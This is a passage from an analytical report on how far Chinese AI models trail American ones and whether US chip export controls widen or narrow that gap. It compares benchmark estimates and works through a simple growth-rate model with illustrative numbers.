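Chips taken from China couldn't supply that much. On the rough estimates cited earlier, the United States has 70% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%, about two-thirds of which comes from foreign chips. Giving American developers all of those chips would increase their compute by about 10%, but only once. Rivalry would have to lead to enough extra spending to supply the rest every year, and there is little evidence that it would. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that Chinese ideas contribute a fifth of the leader's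 efficiency gains, a share nobody has measured. If they contribute only a twentieth, compute growth of 4.2-fold a year would be enough.

The effect on countries behind the frontier is less uncertain. They have less access to chips and models, and most can't replace them at a reasonable cost. Fragmentation can therefore force more of the world to use older or weaker models even if the best ones keep improving as fast as before.

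## Whether the gains from domestic innovation offset the losses

By most careful measurements, the best Chinese models in mid-2026 were four to eight months behind the best American ones. Two years earlier, they had been as much as 14 months behind. The gap narrowed while the United States restricted Chinese developers' access to chips, but this doesn't show that the restrictions failed, because the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

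### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four months to 14, and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model that led the index in those years was American.

Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, or 8 ECI points, between open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026. This gap is now nearly the same as the US-China gap because the best open models are Chinese and most of China's best models are open. In April, for example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 152, and Alibaba's strongest closed model scored 150. The two gaps differed more in 2023 and 2024, when Meta's open Llama models were often ahead of China's.

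The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer gap. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains the difference. On three sets of competition maths problems, V4 scored 96–97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

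The gap also varies by subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one in cybersecurity. Z.ai's own coding comparison placed it between two American models released less than two months apart that spring.

Estimates of the gap with American models varied most for Kimi K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* A pseudonymous blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agents and short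 coding tasks, which Chinese developers have concentrated on. K3 did much worse on hard mathematics, trailing a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Chris McGuire said in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion that K3 was probably about six months behind in cybersecurity. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models succeeded in 20 on average.

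| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 5.3 months, depending on the index |

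The British government's AI Security Institute found that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, The Decoder reports. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was less optimistic about China in July 2026, putting it six to 18 months behind the US and blaming a lack of computing power, not talent, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*.

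Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the AI gap between the US and China at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%.

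These percentages could describe the same gap as the estimates of several months, even though they sound much smaller. The 8-point gap on the ECI is about 5% of the best score that spring, 159. If Epoch AI had added 100 to every score when it set the scale, the same gap would be 3%. Percentages of correct answers also obscure differences between models close to the maximum score. A percentage can still show a trend if the method stays the same, but it is a poor measure of how long China needs to catch up.

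In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) traces this forecast to internal discussions at DeepSeek in October, as described by The Information. DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap was three to six months at the time and could widen to nine if American developers stopped distillation completely.

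### Why an 8-point gap can mean four months or seven

The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, so it takes about seven months to rise by 8 points:

$$\frac{8}{14} \times 12 \approx 6.9 \text{ months}$$

Epoch AI estimated the same gap at four months because it used a lenient test for when an open model had caught up. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model could pass this test even if the closed one was probably a few points better. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average gap was six months.

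Kimi K2.6 shows how much the rule matters. When Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, the best American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, led it by about 6 points.

| How to date the gap | Lag of Kimi K2.6 at release |
|---|---|
| Convert the 6 points at 14 points a year | 5.3 months |
| Count from the first American model with a higher score (Gemini 3 Pro) | 5.0 months |
| Count from the first American model more than 3 points better (Claude Opus 4.6) | 2.4 months |

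The stricter rules are better for estimating how far behind a model probably is, and the lenient one is better for finding the shortest lag the data allow. Epoch AI's estimate may also be too low, because open developers tend to tune their models more to public tests and American companies don't always release their best models. Anthropic's staff, for example, had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

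All of these estimates are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. A forward-looking estimate predicts how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The two are equal if both sides improve steadily at the same rate, but they can differ a lot after the leader makes a jump. From the trend of Chinese models in July, scaling01 calculated that they would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The trend for Moonshot alone gave 8.6 months, and the trend for Z.ai alone gave 8.8. These forecasts are less certain than the backward-looking estimates, but closer to what officials want to know when they ask how much time a lead provides.

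### Why a small gap doesn't show that controls failed

A six-month lag would show that the controls had no effect only if the lag would have been the same without them, which nobody can observe. China has been catching up since 2024, but that could have happened whether the controls slowed it down, helped it or had no effect.

Many other factors affected the gap at the same time. Chinese developers copied the methods behind reasoning models within months. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who said that efficiency also contributed to their progress. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, argues that they have stayed close through distillation and loopholes in the export controls. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a large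 and growing Chinese shortage of computing power, which developers tried to reduce by smuggling chips and using foreign hardware remotely. If these accounts are right, the gap stayed small partly because Chinese developers got around the export controls.

Brookings attributes the compute shortage at Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft announced in January 2025 that it would spend $80 billion on AI data centres. At those spending levels, Alibaba would have fewer chips than Microsoft even if it could buy any chip it wanted. The two causes are hard to separate, because investors may put less money into a company that can't buy the best chips.

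French developers, who could buy Nvidia's chips freely, offer a rough comparison with China's. In May 2025, Mistral's new Medium 3 model scored 135 on the ECI, while DeepSeek's R1, already four months old, scored 139. Access to chips is not enough to reach the frontier. But the comparison doesn't show that restrictions helped DeepSeek, because China has more engineers, larger technology companies and a bigger home market than France.

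The restrictions also kept changing. After the United States cracked down on smuggling in late 2025, more Chinese developers rented chips abroad. Washington loosened its rule on Nvidia's H200 in 2026, but this may have supplied few chips, because Beijing hadn't officially approved the imports when Egypt Independent reported on them. American developers acted against distillation from September 2026, the rule on rented compute followed in November, and Nvidia said on 17 November that it was halting all sales to China, according to Parekh. Restrictions take many months to affect new models, so a change in the gap can rarely be matched to one of these decisions.

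The restrictions of autumn 2026 may be easier to study, because some earlier forecasts are precise enough to check. In July, scaling01 expected Moonshot to reach an ECI of 161 around 23 December and Z.ai around 31 December, with 90% intervals ending in February and April 2027. If neither company has reached that score by May, something has probably slowed them down. Comparing companies would help identify the cause. Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia chips through foreign data centres, so the rule on rented compute should slow it more than a company that owns most of its chips. If both companies slow equally, the cause is more likely to be distillation or something else that affects all developers. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies that own many chips usually have more money too.

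### A break-even rule

Scarcity may lead a developer to find better methods, but the question is whether it finds enough of them to make up for what it lost. This is easiest to calculate with logarithmic growth rates, which simply add up. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows at a rate *g* of

$$g = \ln 4 + \ln 3 = 1.39 + 1.10 \approx 2.5$$

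Suppose that the leader and the follower both grow at this rate. A restriction then lowers the growth of the follower's compute by *x* and the gains it gets from foreign knowledge by *y*, but raises the growth of its domestic efficiency by *z*. Its new growth rate is

$$g - x - y + z$$

The follower therefore speeds up only if *z* is greater than *x* + *y*. If the leader keeps growing at *g*, the follower's lag increases each year by

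$$\frac{x+y-z}{g} \text{ years}$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the follower's compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, so *x* is ln 4 − ln 2.5, or 0.47. Suppose also that losing foreign knowledge subtracts 0.2 from the follower's growth and domestic innovation adds 0.3. Its growth then falls by 0.47 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.37, and its lag increases each year by 0.37/2.5 = 0.15 years, or about 1.8 months. In this example, scarcity has led to more innovation, but not enough to offset the losses. To break even, the follower's efficiency would have to grow 4.8-fold a year instead of threefold.

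| Illustrative case | *x* | *y* | *z* | Change in lag per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 2.5-fold | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +1.8 months |
| Leaky controls, so compute still grows 3.5-fold | 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 months |
| Tight controls, so compute grows only 1.5-fold | 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +4.7 months |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold, with very strong innovation | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 months |

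The size of *x* matters most. If controls leak, a modest amount of extra innovation can leave the follower slightly better off than it would be without them, but if they hold, the same innovation makes up for less than a quarter of the loss. People who say controls backfire and people who say they work could therefore both be right if they are describing controls of different strictness.

Under this rule, the lag can also shrink while a restriction is working. Suppose the leader grows at 2.5 and the follower would grow at 3.0 without the restriction, because catching up is easier than leading. The follower's lag would then fall by 2.4 months a year. With the restriction in the first example, the follower grows at 2.63 and the lag falls by only 0.6 months a year. An observer would see China catching up and might conclude that the controls had failed, although they had prevented three quarters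 of the catching up.

The lag can also mislead if the leader loses the follower's ideas. It then grows more slowly, but only because the frontier has slowed.

### Why scarce compute also reduces innovation

So far the rule has treated *x* and *z* as separate, but a shortage of chips also limits the experiments that researchers need to find better methods. One way to write this is

$$z = i - kx$$

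where *i* is the extra innovation that scarcity encourages and *k* is the loss of efficiency growth for each unit of lost compute growth. If efficiency eventually slows in proportion to compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' basic model, *k* is ln 3/ln 4, or 0.79. In the first example, an *i* of 0.3 then leaves a *z* of −0.07. The developer's researchers try harder but make slightly less progress than before, and the lag grows by 3.6 months a year, twice as much as in the original calculation.

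The break-even condition becomes

$$i > (1+k)\,x + y$$

With the same numbers, *i* would have to be more than 1.04, which is almost as much as all the efficiency gains the developer was making before the restriction. Scarcity would therefore have to nearly double those gains. The loss would build up gradually, so a developer could do well in the first year or two of a shortage and fall behind later.

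### How much innovation is plausible

No one has measured *x*, *y* or *z* for Chinese AI, but studies of patents allow a rough estimate of *z*. In the study of the 2007 China Rule, affected firms increased their patent applications by 41%. If efficiency gains in AI increased by the same proportion, *z* would be 0.45. The World Bank study of the Entity List found a 10% fall in patents, which would make *z* about −0.11. Patents are a poor measure of algorithmic efficiency, so these are only guesses. Both values are below the 0.67 needed to break even in the first example, but the higher one is well above the 0.23 needed with leaky controls.

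Estimates of training compute suggest that Chinese developers get more from their chips than a simple model predicts. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4×10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and that OpenAI used about 7×10²⁵ to train GPT-5, roughly 16 times as many. If both companies had equally good methods, the lag formula would put K2 Thinking about 13 months behind, but it was about seven months behind on the ECI.

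Better methods could explain the difference, but so could distillation, tuning for benchmarks or an error in the estimates. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. It also estimates that xAI used nearly eight times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower, so compute is not a reliable guide to the capability of any one model. Even if Moonshot's methods were better, they might have been just as good without the controls. Applying the rule requires an estimate of the change that the controls caused, and Moonshot's reported efficiency gain between K2 and K3 was about normal for the field.

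Some of the benefit may also be lower prices rather than a shorter lag. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use on five of seven benchmarks than the American model closest to it in price and ability, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A country short of chips can get more work done with a cheaper model even if its best model remains eight months behind.

Innovation in chips works through *x* instead of *z*, and more slowly. Better Chinese chips make Chinese compute grow faster, which could eventually make *x* negative. Suppose the follower in the first example falls behind by 1.8 months a year for three years. To recover the lost 5.3 months over the next three years, with *y* and *z* unchanged, its compute would have to grow 5.2-fold a year. Rapid growth is easier from a small base, but Nvidia's chips will provide more than 25 times as much AI computing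 power as Huawei's in 2026, according to Parekh. The controls could therefore make China fall further behind for several years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry. Whether China benefits overall depends on how much happens in AI during those years.

### Four combinations of pace and openness

The effect of cutting a country off depends heavily on whether the frontier stalls or accelerates. Suppose, again for illustration, that the follower starts six months behind. If chips, models and knowledge keep flowing, it keeps growing at 2.5 when the frontier stalls and shares in any acceleration. If the leader cuts the flows, the follower grows at 2.13 in either case, as in the first example.

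| | Flows open | Flows cut |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier stalls completely | Follower catches up in 6 months | Follower catches up in 7 months |
| Frontier doubles its pace | Follower is 3 months behind after a year | Follower is 10 months behind after a year |

Cutting the flows adds only a month to the follower's lag if the frontier stalls, but seven months in a year if the frontier accelerates. The seven-month figure is probably somewhat too high, because a cut-off follower could also use AI to speed up its own research. If it achieved half of the leader's acceleration, it would be about seven months behind after a year.

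#### If the frontier stalls

A stall in frontier progress favours the follower because the compute needed to match the best model falls as methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, a developer needs a third as much compute to match today's best model after one year and a ninth after two. Older chips, stockpiles and Chinese chips would then be good enough much sooner. Existing knowledge also keeps spreading, while the leader has few new discoveries to keep secret.

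The follower catches up more slowly if whatever stopped the leader also slows the follower. A worldwide chip shortage would do this, and so would a limit to current methods, since progress gets harder as a developer approaches the limit.

The clearest sign of a stall would be an ECI record that stays almost flat for a year or more, even after Epoch AI adds harder benchmarks. The gap in points would shrink steadily, but the gap in months could be misleading. If the leader stops improving today and the follower is six months behind, then in three months the follower will reach the level the leader had three months before it stopped, so it will still be six months behind by the usual definition. The lag will drop to zero only when the follower catches up completely.

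If flows stayed open, Chinese and American developers would soon score similarly on both private and public tests, and would compete mainly on price. If flows were cut, the same would probably happen somewhat later, with Chinese developers matching the frontier using models trained on Chinese chips. The price of smuggled chips should also fall, since developers would no longer need the newest ones to keep up.

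Public results could be flat without a stall, though, because American companies may be keeping stronger models to themselves. scaling01 suspects this explained much of China's apparent catch-up in July. The evidence for a stall would be stronger if METR or government testers, who sometimes get early access, also found no improvement in unreleased models.

#### If the frontier accelerates

If a follower matches each of the leader's advances six months later, its lag in time stays constant, but its gap in ECI points eventually doubles if the frontier starts moving twice as fast.

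If AI can do research, an advantage in compute could also compound. A developer with more chips can run more AI researchers and more of their experiments. The better methods they find make each chip more useful, which allows still more research. Suppose the leader starts with seven times the follower's effective compute, both add chips at the same rate, and the speed of research rises with the fifth root of effective compute. The leader's research is then about 1.5 times as fast. If the follower's efficiency triples in a year, the leader's increases fivefold, and its advantage grows from sevenfold to almost twelvefold. After a second year, the advantage is 24-fold.

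This assumes that nobody copies the leader and that new methods don't become harder to find. Copying alone could stop the compounding, which is one reason American developers have started to guard their models' answers more closely. Chinese developers can also use AI to speed up their own work. K3 matched Claude Fable 5 on a test of writing efficient low-level code for AI chips, and researchers need such code for almost every experiment. The compounding is plausible, but its strength is unknown.

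If the frontier accelerates and flows stay open, the ECI record will rise much faster than 14 points a year and Chinese scores will rise at a similar pace. The gap in points would stay roughly the same, but the gap in months would shrink. Chinese companies would keep renting foreign chips and would release models more often.

If the flows are cut, the gap should widen in both points and months. Chinese developers would take longer between releases, use more of their compute for customers and less for research, and fall further behind on private tests than on public ones. Skilled people might leave the field. One researcher at a large Chinese company told The Information that he and many colleagues were considering giving up model training, Parekh reports.

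Late 2026 looks most like this last case. The frontier is above its earlier trend, and the United States has restricted rented chips just as American developers are making distillation harder. Tencent has said that its next model will take longer. When Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November, K3 was about 18 points behind on scaling01's preliminary score, at a level the frontier had passed nine months earlier. But newer Chinese models may well score higher than K3, and the restrictions came too late to explain a gap that opened mostly between July and November. The models that Chinese developers release in the first half of 2027 will be better evidence, because they will have been trained with the chips those developers still have.
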